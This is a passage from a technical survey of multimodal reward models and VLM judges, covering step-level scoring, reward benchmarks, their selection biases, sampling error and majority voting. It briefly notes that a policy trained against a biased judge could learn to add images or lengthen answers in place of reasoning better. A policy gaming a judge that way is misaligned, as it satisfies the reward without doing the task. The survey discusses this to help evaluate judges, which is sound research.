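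In practice, noise seems to matter more than the table suggests. When VisualPRM chose among eight solutions, ranking them by mean step score gave 41.1% accuracy, the minimum gave 40.4% and the maximum gave 35.9%. The maximum did worst because most solutions have an easy opening step that scores close to 1. Tu and colleagues got the best results from averaging the scores of the last two to four steps, but averaging the last two beat using the last step alone by only about half a point.

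No rule for combining step scores can correct bad ones. URSA, an 8B process reward model trained mainly on maths, gave the misread parallelogram solution a mean of 0.891 and the correct one 0.718. It scored the correct solution's final step, which calculates 44 m, at 0.297. Every step of the misread solution scored about 0.8 or higher, so it would have ranked higher under all four rules. ViLPRM ranked the two correctly, giving the correct solution 0.820 and the misread one 0.759.

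### Outcome scores against step scores

Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches using seven VLMs with no special reward training: GPT-4o and six open models with 3B to 8B parameters. GPT-4o wrote up to 16 solutions per question, and each VLM chose one, either by acting as an outcome reward model or by scoring every step from 1 to 5. The questions came from MMStar, MathVista, MathVerse, MMMU Pro and RealWorldQA.

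Neither approach was consistently better. Outcome scores did better on the first four tasks, by an average of 0.3 points, while step scores did better by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday photos. One would expect step scores to help more on the first four tasks, since those contain most of the formal reasoning. How well a model answered questions was also almost unrelated to how well it scored steps.

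The effect depended more on how much a question relied on the image. On MathVerse questions that rely mostly on text, choosing answers by either kind of score raised accuracy by more than three points over GPT-4o's single greedy answer. On questions that rely mostly on the diagram, both kinds lowered accuracy by about two points, and splitting solutions into steps didn't make up for the judge's inability to read the diagram.

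The researchers then built the ViLBench benchmark from 600 of these questions, choosing ones on which the six open models did better with step scores than with outcome scores. On the finished benchmark, three of those models did better with step scores by 3.0 points when GPT-4o wrote the solutions, but the researchers had also used GPT-4o's solutions to choose the questions. The advantage was 0.3 and 0.9 points with solutions from two smaller VLMs, and there was none with o1's. The selection seems mostly to reflect quirks of GPT-4o's solutions, rather than a need for step scores.

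ViLPRM averaged 31.5% on this benchmark across the four solution writers, compared with 30.2% for the same VLM without training and 30.6% for URSA. The gains are small, but ViLPRM is less than half the size of URSA and was trained on less than a tenth as much data.

The evidence for step scores is stronger when the reward model is trained on step labels. Wang and colleagues trained an outcome model on nearly the same data as VisualPRM, but with one label per solution. When each model chose among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM scored 1.5 points higher. With 128 solutions, VisualPRM reached 44.0% and the outcome model 39.7%, while taking the most common answer gave 40.9%. With 128 solutions from a different VLM, MiniCPM-V2.6, the lead was smaller, at 2.2 points.

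The two sets of results are compatible if untrained VLMs are poor at scoring steps. Wang and colleagues prompted an untrained InternVL2.5-8B to score steps and found that it marked nearly every step correct and chose solutions about as well as random selection (33.2% against 33.0%).

Ong and colleagues found that their process reward model could work better when it scored complete solutions than when it picked each next step as the solution was being written. A complete solution gives the model more information, and one bad choice early on can't end the search.

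### Finding the wrong step

Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test judging in more detail in *VLRMBench*. They made 12,634 questions from 1,000 checked reasoning chains about maths, hallucinations and multiple images. In eight tasks, the model must identify which steps contain a fault, such as a planted error, an object that isn't in the image, a wrong spatial relation or needless repetition. In two outcome tasks, it must score a good chain above a damaged one or predict from the first few steps whether the final answer will be right. In the last two, it must write a critique that either explains an error or corrects it.

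The step tasks use the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the faulty steps without flagging many sound ones. Results for four of the 26 models are below. The last column shows how often the model's explanation of an error was preferred to GPT-4o's.

| Model | Step tasks (F1) | Outcome tasks (accuracy, %) | Explanations preferred to GPT-4o's (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4 | 64.4 | 32.8 |
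| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 79.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.6 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 66.3 | – |

The models score almost the same at finding faulty steps but differ widely on the other tasks, so a single score would be a poor guide to which one to use. Open models under 10B averaged only 29.8 on the step tasks. Spatial relations were especially hard, and open models above 40B averaged 23.4 on these, compared with 53.8 on general planted errors. Long chains were harder too. GPT-4o scored 77.8 on chains of up to ten steps and 68.6 on those with more than 15.

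QVQ-72B, which generated the original chains, scored just 34.3 on the step tasks. It often answered the question when it had been told to judge the steps. All of these models are now old. GPT-4o inserted the errors, which may have helped it find them.

VisualProcessBench, Wang and colleagues' human-labeled test set, contains mistakes that VLMs actually made. Its score averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets 50. The labels aren't perfect. One published example marks a correct definition of range, the maximum minus the minimum, as incorrect.

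VisualPRM scored 62.0 when it came out in March 2025, and a re-evaluation in *VRPRM* (2025) gave 62.2. Ong and colleagues' 7B model scored 58.6, but they had deliberately left advanced maths out of its training data, and most of the benchmark is maths.

A year after VisualPRM, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, reached 67.5 with EVPV-PRM, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.1. Their method checks what each step assumes about the image:

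1. The VLM that writes the solution states the visual fact behind each step, such as "the height is 12 m", or says that the step needs none.
2. A separate model lists the lengths, angles and relations in the image, once per question.
3. A program compares the two lists and calculates one reliability score for the solution. A single unsupported fact lowers it sharply.
4. If reliability is low, the scores of all steps that depend on the image move towards neutral.

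If a reward model gives the misread first step +0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, low reliability might cut this to +0.08. But the same rule would turn a correct −0.8 into −0.08, weakening the penalty when the reward model detects the misreading. The method helps on balance when the reward model usually misses such errors.

Adding this check to six general VLMs raised their scores by 0.7 to 6.9 points. The models also received the list of facts as evidence, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than the adjustment. The facts clearly matter, because results got steadily worse as the researchers corrupted them.

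Two later papers address the same concern during training. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a process reward model, Perceval, to penalise specific tokens during GRPO. In the parallelogram solution, the penalty could fall on "the height is 12 m" and not on the trigonometry.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) rewards perception without labelling it directly. The policy describes the diagram in writing, and a text-only model tries to solve the problem from that description. If the description gave the height as 12 m, the text-only model would get 47.7 m, and the policy would earn no reward for perception. This check resembles labelling by continuation, except that the second model can't correct a misreading by looking at the diagram. It could still guess the right answer, though, and the check would miss a wrong detail that doesn't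 affect the answer.

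## The benchmarks and what models score on them

A reward benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label marking the best one. A model's score depends heavily on how the builders chose the pairs. In late 2024, Gemini models got more than 95% right on randomly drawn pairs about images, but at most 67.2% on VL-RewardBench, whose pairs come from the same datasets.

### VL-RewardBench

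*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs, of which later papers use 1,247. The 183 general pairs come from VLFeedback and WildVision, and the 749 hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. The other 318 test reasoning, using answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to questions from MathVerse and from MMMU-Pro, a set of college exam questions with images.

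The general and hallucination pairs had to pass a filter that keeps only hard ones:

1. Four small VLMs (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge every pair three times, with the answers in random order.
2. A program takes each model's majority verdict and keeps a pair only if all four models got it wrong. This left 3,785 pairs.
3. People discard pairs with a wrong label, two wrong answers, a poor image or a difference only in style. This left 932.

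The human check is essential because when all four models disagree with a label, they are sometimes right. Some labels remain debatable even after it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. With two equally common labels, that would correspond to agreement on about 85% of pairs. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion.

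Each of the four models should score close to 0% on the filtered pairs, but Qwen2-VL-7B got 19.1% on hallucination and 31.6% on general questions in the final test, presumably because its verdicts vary with answer order and sampling. It got 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which weren't filtered. Its overall score of 28.3% therefore doesn't mean that it judges worse than chance in ordinary use.

Related models have much of the same handicap. Qwen2-VL-72B, which is ten times larger, scored 32.8% on hallucination, and another version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 20.1%. But unrelated models also did badly, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision at 22.4% and GPT-4o mini at 34.5%, so VLMs from different developers evidently make many of the same mistakes.

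Mistakes that a judge shares with the filter models can lower its score a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new judge gets 95% of 10,000 random pairs right, making 500 errors, and the filter keeps 400 of the pairs. If the judge's errors are unrelated to those of the four filter models, about 20 of them fall among the 400 pairs, and it still scores 95%. If it shares enough of their mistakes that 130 of its errors fall there, it scores 67.5%, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro. VL-RewardBench is therefore a good test of whether a judge avoids common VLM mistakes, but a developer can't use its scores to estimate how many errors to expect on ordinary data.

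The filter also distorts comparisons between model families. InternVL2-8B, which was not used in the filter, beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 22 points on hallucination but by only 8 on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The filter also affects the measured gains from training. LLaVA-Critic gained up to 14.7 points over its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is closely related to one of the filter models. Almost any training that changes the base model's behavior could produce some of that gain.

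For the reasoning pairs, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the labels, and people then checked them against the known answers. They included only pairs in which the two answers' word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o later scored highest on reasoning, at 70.5%, six points ahead of the next model. Its part in the labelling may have helped, especially where both answers were correct and the label depended on which reasoning was more complete.

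#### Perception and reasoning errors

Li and colleagues also tagged 895 pairs by the kind of error in the worse answer. In 531 pairs the error was about whether an object was present, in 184 it was about recognising text, scenes, faces or positions, in 69 it was about an attribute such as colour, and in 60 it was about a count. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9% of the object-presence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%.

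VL-RewardBench concludes that judges are held back mainly by perception. Its comparison of perception and reasoning is unfair, because the perception pairs were filtered to keep ones that a group of models got wrong, and the reasoning pairs weren't. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is unrelated to the filter models, did better on hallucination than on reasoning (72.5% against 64.2%). The filter can also explain why a larger model improved more on perception. Qwen2-VL's counting error rate fell from 74.1% at 7B to 55.9% at 72B, whereas scaling reduced reasoning errors by only 6.0 points on average. The 7B model was one of the filter models, so the counting pairs were chosen partly because it failed on them, and almost any other model would do better.

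At release, Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 67.2% overall accuracy and 62.5% macro accuracy. GPT-4o scored 65.8% and 62.4%, and the best open model, Llama 3.2 90B, scored 56.2% and 53.9%. Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy, although the 183 general pairs then count for a third of the score.

### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a larger set, built without selecting for pairs that judges get wrong. It has 5,211 pairs: 623 on general correctness, 654 on general preference, 630 on specialist knowledge, 514 on maths, 582 on code, 508 on social bias, 500 on toxicity, and 1,200 short questions about images.

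For the general categories, two of six VLMs answered each prompt, and three annotators compared the answers. If one answer was correct and the other wrong, the pair went into the correctness category. If both were correct or both wrong, it went into the preference category. In pilot rounds, all three annotators agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. This rose to 75% after the researchers told them to count only major errors and omissions.

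The knowledge and maths pairs avoid two problems common in preference data: paired answers that come from different models, and correct results reached through flawed reasoning. A single VLM answers each question ten times, and the researchers pair one answer that reaches the known result with one that doesn't. Specialists, paid $250 an hour through an annotation company, then check the reasoning in the correct answer. They rejected about 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed even though the result was right, so training pairs made from answer keys alone may reward flawed reasoning.

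Other categories test judging less directly. In the image questions, one answer is the correct option or number and the other is wrong, so a judge mainly needs to be able to answer the question. In the bias pairs, the prompt might show a person and ask whether they are rich or poor, and the better answer is always "unclear". A judge's preference for or against that word decides nearly all 508 pairs, which helps explain why scores range from 20.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That gap changes overall accuracy on the released benchmark by about eight points.

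The toxicity pairs ask whether a meme is mean. They come from Hateful Memes, a dataset whose licence is too restrictive for the researchers to redistribute it, so the public download has only 4,711 pairs. Removing the 500 pairs changes a judge's accuracy from A to

A + 0.106 × (A − T)

where T is its accuracy on toxicity. Since every judge found toxicity hard, all the stronger ones gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 72.0% to 73.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.0% to 73.4%, and GPT-4o from 71.5% to 72.8%. A newer judge tested on the download therefore starts with an advantage of a little over a point against the scores in the original paper. That is small, but some papers claim improvements of about that size.

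At release, the three proprietary models were nearly tied, while Llama 3.2 90B scored 62.4%. Code and toxicity were hard for every judge; the top scores were 65.1% and 60.6%, respectively. On the image questions, the proprietary models scored 86% to 87%.

### MM-RLHF-RewardBench

The MM-RLHF project's own benchmark has 170 human-labelled pairs. It measures pairwise accuracy and a stricter metric, Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the judge ranks all of that prompt's pairs correctly. A judge with an independent 80% chance of ranking each pair correctly would get all four pairs of a four-pair prompt right only 41% of the time. In practice, errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the drop from accuracy to Acc+ is usually smaller than this calculation suggests.

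With 170 pairs, sampling error is large. For a judge that scores 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 170) ≈ 3.1 points

which gives a 95% margin of about six points either way. If two judges' errors were independent, a difference of less than eight or nine points between them could easily be chance. (Judges tend to fail on the same pairs, which makes a comparison somewhat more precise.) Acc+ is noisier still because there are fewer prompts than pairs.

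Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 170 pairs in this benchmark. GPT-5 got 122 right (71.8%), Gemini 2.5 Pro got 120 (70.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 119 (70.0%). An untrained Qwen3-VL-4B got 136 (80.0%). This result alone is not enough evidence to choose a 4B open model over all three.

The benchmark also covers video, but with only ten distinct questions, by Zhang and colleagues' count in VideoRewardBench.

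### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) has 4,000 pairs in four equal parts. Three concern generated images: making an image from text, editing one, and writing answers that mix text with new images. The fourth, reasoning, is the closest to judging a VLM. It has questions about existing images, and the answers may include sketches as well as text.

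For the three generation tasks, the researchers also used models to remove easy pairs, but their method was fairer than VL-RewardBench's. Nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pair if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed with each other. They did this whether or not the verdicts matched human preferences, so the filter doesn't by itself push any judge's score below chance. It still limits the nine judges' average score, because at most 16 of the 18 verdicts agree on any remaining pair. Gemini 3 Pro could have a slight advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it wasn't one of the nine judges and they were.

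Gemini 3 Pro's biggest lead is on reasoning, where the researchers built the pairs differently, so the filter can't explain it. Three people checked each answer's reasoning. A chosen answer had to be correct, and all three had to agree that its reasoning had no major flaw. A rejected answer either had a wrong result or reached the right one through reasoning that all three called seriously flawed.

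Every judge sees each pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. In tests first published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3%, ahead of GPT-5 (72.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (70.9%). The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 64.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 59.7%. On reasoning alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% and GPT-5 70.2%, while no open model exceeded 57.3%. The human figure, above 90%, is how often the annotators agreed with one another on the generation pairs that passed quality control. Hu and colleagues had already removed pairs whose ratings differed widely or averaged close to a tie, and about half of the rated pairs were left out of the benchmark, so people would agree less often on unselected pairs.

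Kumar and colleagues' MJ1 later reached 77.0%, 0.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro, but the margin of error on each score is about 1.3 points. MJ1 is ahead on generated and edited images but behind on mixed text and images (73.5% against 76.4%) and on reasoning (76.4% against 79.5%). Gemini 3 Pro therefore has the better published result for judging VLM answers, and MJ1's claim to a new record depends on its scores for generated and edited images.

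#### What the judges got wrong

Judges can be heavily biased toward answers with images. On reasoning pairs where only one answer included an image, GPT-4.1 was right 81.5% of the time when that answer was correct, but 13.5% of the time when the text-only answer was correct. GPT-5 scored 88.0% and 40.0% on the same two sets, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.0% and 72.0%. GPT-4.1 seems to have preferred the illustrated answer almost regardless of whether it was right, so a policy trained against such a judge would soon learn to add images.

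Developers whose VLM writes only text can ignore these pairs, and GPT-5 scores much higher without them. On a subset of the reasoning task with only text answers, GPT-5 scored 83.8%, Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9% and UnifiedReward 55.1%. UnifiedReward scored only 1.4 points more than the base model it was trained from.

On the generation tasks, the top judges were also less accurate when both outputs came from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs of images from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. This matters for training and Best-of-N, where all the candidates come from one policy. On reasoning, the pattern was weak or absent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate when both answers came from the same model.

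### Video

Zhang and colleagues built VideoRewardBench from ten existing video datasets. Its 1,563 pairs cover long descriptions, short perception questions, knowledge, reasoning and safety, with videos of up to ten minutes. For perception, knowledge and reasoning, the researchers first removed questions that a strong model could answer without seeing the video, then removed those that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly. Image benchmarks would also benefit from the first filter.

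That second filter selects hard questions rather than misjudged pairs, so the handicap for related models is less direct than in VL-RewardBench. The handicap probably remains for the short questions, where choosing the better answer is nearly the same task as answering the question. Qwen2-VL-72B scored only 38.0% on these, compared with 68.9% on long descriptions, which did not go through that filter.

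The researchers labelled each category differently. Three people compared the long descriptions, and the researchers dropped the pairs with the clearest winner. For knowledge and reasoning, one model wrote both answers, and the researchers discarded a pair if anyone objected to the reasoning in the correct answer. For the short questions, they used existing answer keys. For safety, the chosen answer resists a harmful request and the rejected one complies, and the researchers matched the two for length. Across the benchmark, chosen answers average 102.9 words and rejected ones 104.6.

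Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at release with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% and the open LLaVA-Critic-72B at 63.0%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the three are effectively tied. The paper's abstract lists GPT-4o as the top performer, at 57.0%, but nine judges score higher in the paper's own results table. Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat its 7B sibling in every category except safety, where it scored so much lower (44.7% against 80.1%) that its overall score was also lower.

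### Ranking several answers

Best-of-N requires a judge to pick the best of several answers, which pairwise accuracy measures only indirectly. If a judge had an 80% chance of preferring the best of four answers in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, that answer would win all three of its comparisons only 51% of the time.

Yang and colleagues made two benchmarks with four answers per question, so random guessing scores 25%. MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts based on what people asked in a public VLM demonstration. People ranked answers from eight models, and the researchers drew four of these answers for each prompt. MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions, with answers from 19 models.

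For the videos, people made about 94,000 pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings. Some of these formed loops (A over B, B over C, C over A). The researchers combined the comparisons into a graph with 57,998 links, then deleted more than a fifth of the links to remove all the loops, leaving 45,036. This gives a consistent ranking for each question, but where the evidence was nearly balanced, the choice of a single best answer is somewhat arbitrary.

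GPT-5 picked the best image answer 87.1% of the time, 14 points above the next-best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also wrote some of the answers, so any preference for its own writing would raise its score if people often ranked those answers first. A test without GPT-5's answers would help check for this. The judges are close together on video, where GPT-5 scored 50.1% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.3%.

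These scores come from comparing all six pairs among the four answers and counting wins. A judge can also read all four answers at once and name the best, which takes one call instead of six. GPT-5 did equally well with both methods. Switching to the single call lowered InternVL3-78B from 65.0% to 52.1% on images and R1-Reward from 58.8% to 40.0%, but raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 60.8% to 67.5%. R1-Reward learned to compare two answers, and that skill does not seem to extend to four in one prompt.

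### Separate criteria

A single label can't show that an answer is better in some ways and worse in others. For example, a detailed description of a parked motorcycle that mentions a rider who isn't there might win on detail but lose on factual accuracy. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses separate human labels for each criterion, with five criteria for open-ended answers and five for reasoning. The benchmark contains 425 prompts and 1,425 labels, and in 315 of the prompts at least two criteria favour different answers.

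The pairs come from 11 VLMs. Among the reasoning pairs, the researchers kept only those in which both answers were right or both were wrong, because a difference in correctness would outweigh any other difference between them. Next, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the overall quality of each pair, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all three agreed. Nine doctoral students then labelled the remaining pairs one criterion at a time, with three students per pair.

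Besides ordinary accuracy on each criterion, Xiong and colleagues report three metrics:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with a conflict where the judge also gives different verdicts on some pair of conflicting criteria. It gets credit even if it has them the wrong way round.
- Conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting criterion pairs on which both verdicts are right.

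The strongest proprietary judges, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a pluralistic accuracy of 32.8% on open-ended answers and 53.2% on reasoning. Their accuracy on individual criteria is higher, because this metric requires a judge to get every criterion for a prompt right, and each prompt has more than three on average. A judge with an independent 72% chance of getting each criterion right would get all of them right about a third of the time.

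Of the 299 open-ended prompts, 206 have a conflict. A judge that formed one overall impression and repeated it for every criterion would fail all 206, so it could score at most 31.1%, by getting the other 93 right. The best judge scores barely above that. This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the judge ignores the criteria, since it may lose points on easy prompts and gain them on conflicts. On reasoning prompts, the same kind of judge could score at most 13.5%. The best judges exceed that, so they must be applying the criteria separately at least some of the time.

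Judges fine-tuned on overall preferences improved mainly at checking answers against the image. They did not improve at telling the criteria apart, which is to be expected when each pair in the training data has only one label.

Jin and colleagues' Omni-RewardBench also gives the judge a written criterion with each pair. Another benchmark has the same name, so an "Omni-RewardBench score" is ambiguous unless the source paper is named. M-JudgeBench, from Chen and colleagues, tests whether judges can reject a wrong answer even when it is long. OSReward, from July 2026, compares 27 judges on computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at the screen.

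### Later scores and repeat tests

The table compares scores at release with those of three proprietary models from 2025. The three models' scores come from Yang and colleagues' April 2026 tests, except those on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which come from Hu and colleagues. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a judge that scores 70%. All figures are percentages except the number of test items and the margin, which is in percentage points.

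| Benchmark | Test items | Leading score at release | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Margin |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VL-RewardBench (macro) | 1,250 | 62.5 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 75.0 | 68.6 | 70.5 | ±3.0 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 (4,711 public) | 72.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 64.6 | 78.2 | 82.4 | ±1.3 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 85.0 (MM-RLHF-Reward) | 71.8 | 70.0 | 70.6 | ±6.9 |
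| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 76.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 72.2 | – | 70.9 | ±1.4 |
| VideoRewardBench (macro) | 1,563 | 64.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 68.2 | 67.5 | 63.2 | ±2.3 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of 4) | 240 | 87.1 (GPT-5) | 87.1 | 72.9 | 71.2 | ±5.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of 4) | 495 | 52.3 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 50.1 | 49.1 | 49.7 | ±4.0 |

Scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 are now out of date, so a new reward model that beats GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench has only beaten a model from 2024. Even the models in the table are no longer a demanding baseline, since the reward model in *DT2IT-MRM* did better than the newer GPT-5.2 on the three image benchmarks combined.

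GPT-5's 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench is hard to believe, because GPT-4o scored 71.5% at release and GPT-5 is well ahead of GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The prompt, missing verdicts, or refusals in some categories could each have lowered the score, and we can't tell which without a breakdown by category. The score should not count as evidence that GPT-5 judges images poorly.

Repeat tests of smaller judges show how much the setup can affect scores. On VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported a macro accuracy of 38.4% for R1-Reward, while Yang and colleagues got 61.2%. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.9%, while Yang and colleagues got 14.7%, including 1.4% on safety. The scoring program probably couldn't find a valid verdict in most of the outputs, because no plausible preference for worse answers would produce 1.4% on pairs where one answer helps with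 a harmful request.

In the repeat test, R1-Reward beat its base model, which scored 55.3%. This recovery also makes missing verdicts the likelier explanation for its original failure on video. R1-Reward was most of the evidence that reinforcement learning damages a judge's transfer from images to video, so that claim now looks much weaker.

### Choosing a benchmark

A developer who wants to catch hallucinations can start with the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, after removing any that overlap with the training data. The developer also needs randomly drawn pairs to estimate how many bad examples a filter would let through in practice, because the pairs selected for the benchmark greatly overstate the error rate.

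MR²Bench's format suits testing judges for Best-of-N, and both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2 report that their scores correlate strongly with Best-of-N results. The knowledge and maths pairs in Multimodal RewardBench are also useful because both answers come from one model, as in Best-of-N. A judge used to supply rewards for reinforcement learning needs the same tests, plus M-JudgeBench's length contrasts, because a policy can learn to write longer answers much faster than it can learn to reason better. If the developer plans to change the judge's instructions from task to task, Multi-Crit can be used to test whether the judge follows them. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is too small to distinguish between two good judges.

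Published scores can narrow the choice to a few judges, but the final comparison should use answers from the developer's own policy. With 400 labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for a judge that scores near 70%. Comparing two judges' verdicts on each pair gives a more precise result than comparing their overall scores. For example, if judge A is right and judge B wrong on 50 of the 400 pairs, and the reverse happens on 30, A leads by five points. Judged from the two overall scores alone, that lead could well be due to chance. But if the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 80 pairs where they differ would occur only about 3% of the time. The developer should run every pair in both orders and count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

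## Asking the judge several times and taking a vote

A developer can also run the chosen judge more than once on each pair. A generative judge samples its words, so at any temperature above 0 it can reach different verdicts on the same pair. One judgement of the motorcycle photo might mention the empty seat and pick answer B, which says nobody is riding, while the next describes a rider who isn't there and picks answer A. Taking the more common of K verdicts removes such errors if the judge usually gets the pair right, but it uses up to K times as much compute.

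### Counting the votes

In VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues sampled up to nine judgements per pair at temperature 1.0 and swapped the order of the two answers in half of the runs. Counting the votes therefore requires matching each "first" or "second" to the answer it referred to.

Swapping the order matters because voting would otherwise reinforce order bias. Suppose B is the better answer, and a judge picks it 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. If B always comes second, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely. If each order gets half the runs, B gets about 70% of the votes and wins almost every large vote. An odd K can't be split evenly between the two orders. With nine runs, a judge that always picks the first answer will vote five to four for whichever answer came first more often, which looks like a close decision. With ten runs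 split evenly, the same judge produces a tie, which at least exposes the problem.

Semi-scalar models give a number after each critique, so a developer can add up each answer's scores instead of counting wins. Suppose three runs give answer B scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and answer A scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. A wins two of the three runs. But the model critiques each answer separately, so the pairing of scores is arbitrary. If A's scores had come in the order 1.3, 0.5, 1.0, B would have won all three. The sums, 4.0 for B and 2.8 for A, don't depend on the order. In Zhang and colleagues' test, MM-RLHF-Reward gained nothing from majority voting but rose from 54.5% to 56.5% when they summed the scores of seven runs.

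Running a scalar model several times does not improve its judgment, because it calculates its score directly from the hidden state without sampling any tokens. Every run on the same input gives the same score, whatever the temperature. Averaging different scalar models can help, however. *BaseReward* gained 3.5 points on VL-RewardBench by averaging two.

### When voting helps

If a judge gets a particular pair right with probability p, the chance that a majority of K separate judgements is right (for odd K) is

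V = Σ C(K, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(K−k), summed over every k above K/2

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements out of K. With five votes, a p of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and a p of 0.3 becomes 0.16. Voting makes the judge more consistent on every pair, including the pairs it usually gets wrong.

The effect of voting on overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs the judge usually gets right and pairs it usually gets wrong. The table shows two invented judges. Judge X is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of pairs and 0.3 on the other 40%. Judge Y is right with probability 0.9 on 30% of pairs and 0.4 on the other 70%.

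| Votes (K) | Judge X (%) | Judge Y (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 52.0 |
| 9 | 62.8 | 48.6 |
| 15 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| No limit | 60.0 | 30.0 |

With a single vote, accuracy is the average of p over all pairs. As votes are added, it approaches the share of pairs where p is above 0.5. Judge X gains three points by the fifth vote and then slowly loses them, because accuracy rises quickly to near 100% on pairs where p is above 0.5 but takes longer to fall to zero on pairs where p is below 0.5. Judge Y is right more than half the time on single judgements, yet its accuracy falls with every added vote. So a judge's accuracy on single judgements is not enough to predict whether voting will help.

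Temperature changes p itself. For a judge that writes its verdict without reasoning first, halving the temperature squares the odds of a right verdict. If such a judge is right 60% of the time on a given pair at temperature 1.0, it is right 69% of the time at 0.5, 88% at 0.2, and always at 0. A majority vote of nine judgements at temperature 1.0 is right 73% of the time, less often than a single judgement at 0.2. On a pair where the judge is right only 40% of the time at 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.2 cuts that to 12%.

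When the responses are always shown in the same order, a large vote from a judge that doesn't reason first converges on the verdict from a single run with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Voting can help more when the judge does reason first, because sampling can explore several lines of reasoning, while greedy decoding follows only one.

### Why two benchmarks disagree

VL-RewardBench and VideoRewardBench both tested voting and reached opposite conclusions. The table gives the change in accuracy from a single judgement to a vote over several.

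| Judge | Benchmark | Votes | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | VL-RewardBench | 7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | VL-RewardBench | 5 | −1.7 |
| Molmo-72B | VL-RewardBench | 5 | −2.6 |
| R1-Reward | VideoRewardBench | 9 | +14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | VideoRewardBench | 9 | +10.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | VideoRewardBench | 9 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoRewardBench | 9 | +5.5 |

On VL-RewardBench, voting raised GPT-4o's macro accuracy from 60.3% to 62.7%, but GPT-4o mini's stayed about the same however many votes were taken. Li and colleagues concluded that methods for scaling inference may not transfer directly from text to judging images. Zhang and colleagues blame the settings Li and colleagues used, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.2. They consider 1.0 appropriate for most multimodal reward models.

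#### The case against the low temperature

The top-p setting probably matters more than the temperature here. It restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, added in order until their combined probability reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the most likely token is the only candidate if its probability is at least 20%. The likelier of two verdicts has a probability of about 50% or more, so the judge always picks it, and most words of an explanation are just as fixed. Repeated runs in the same order should therefore be almost identical.

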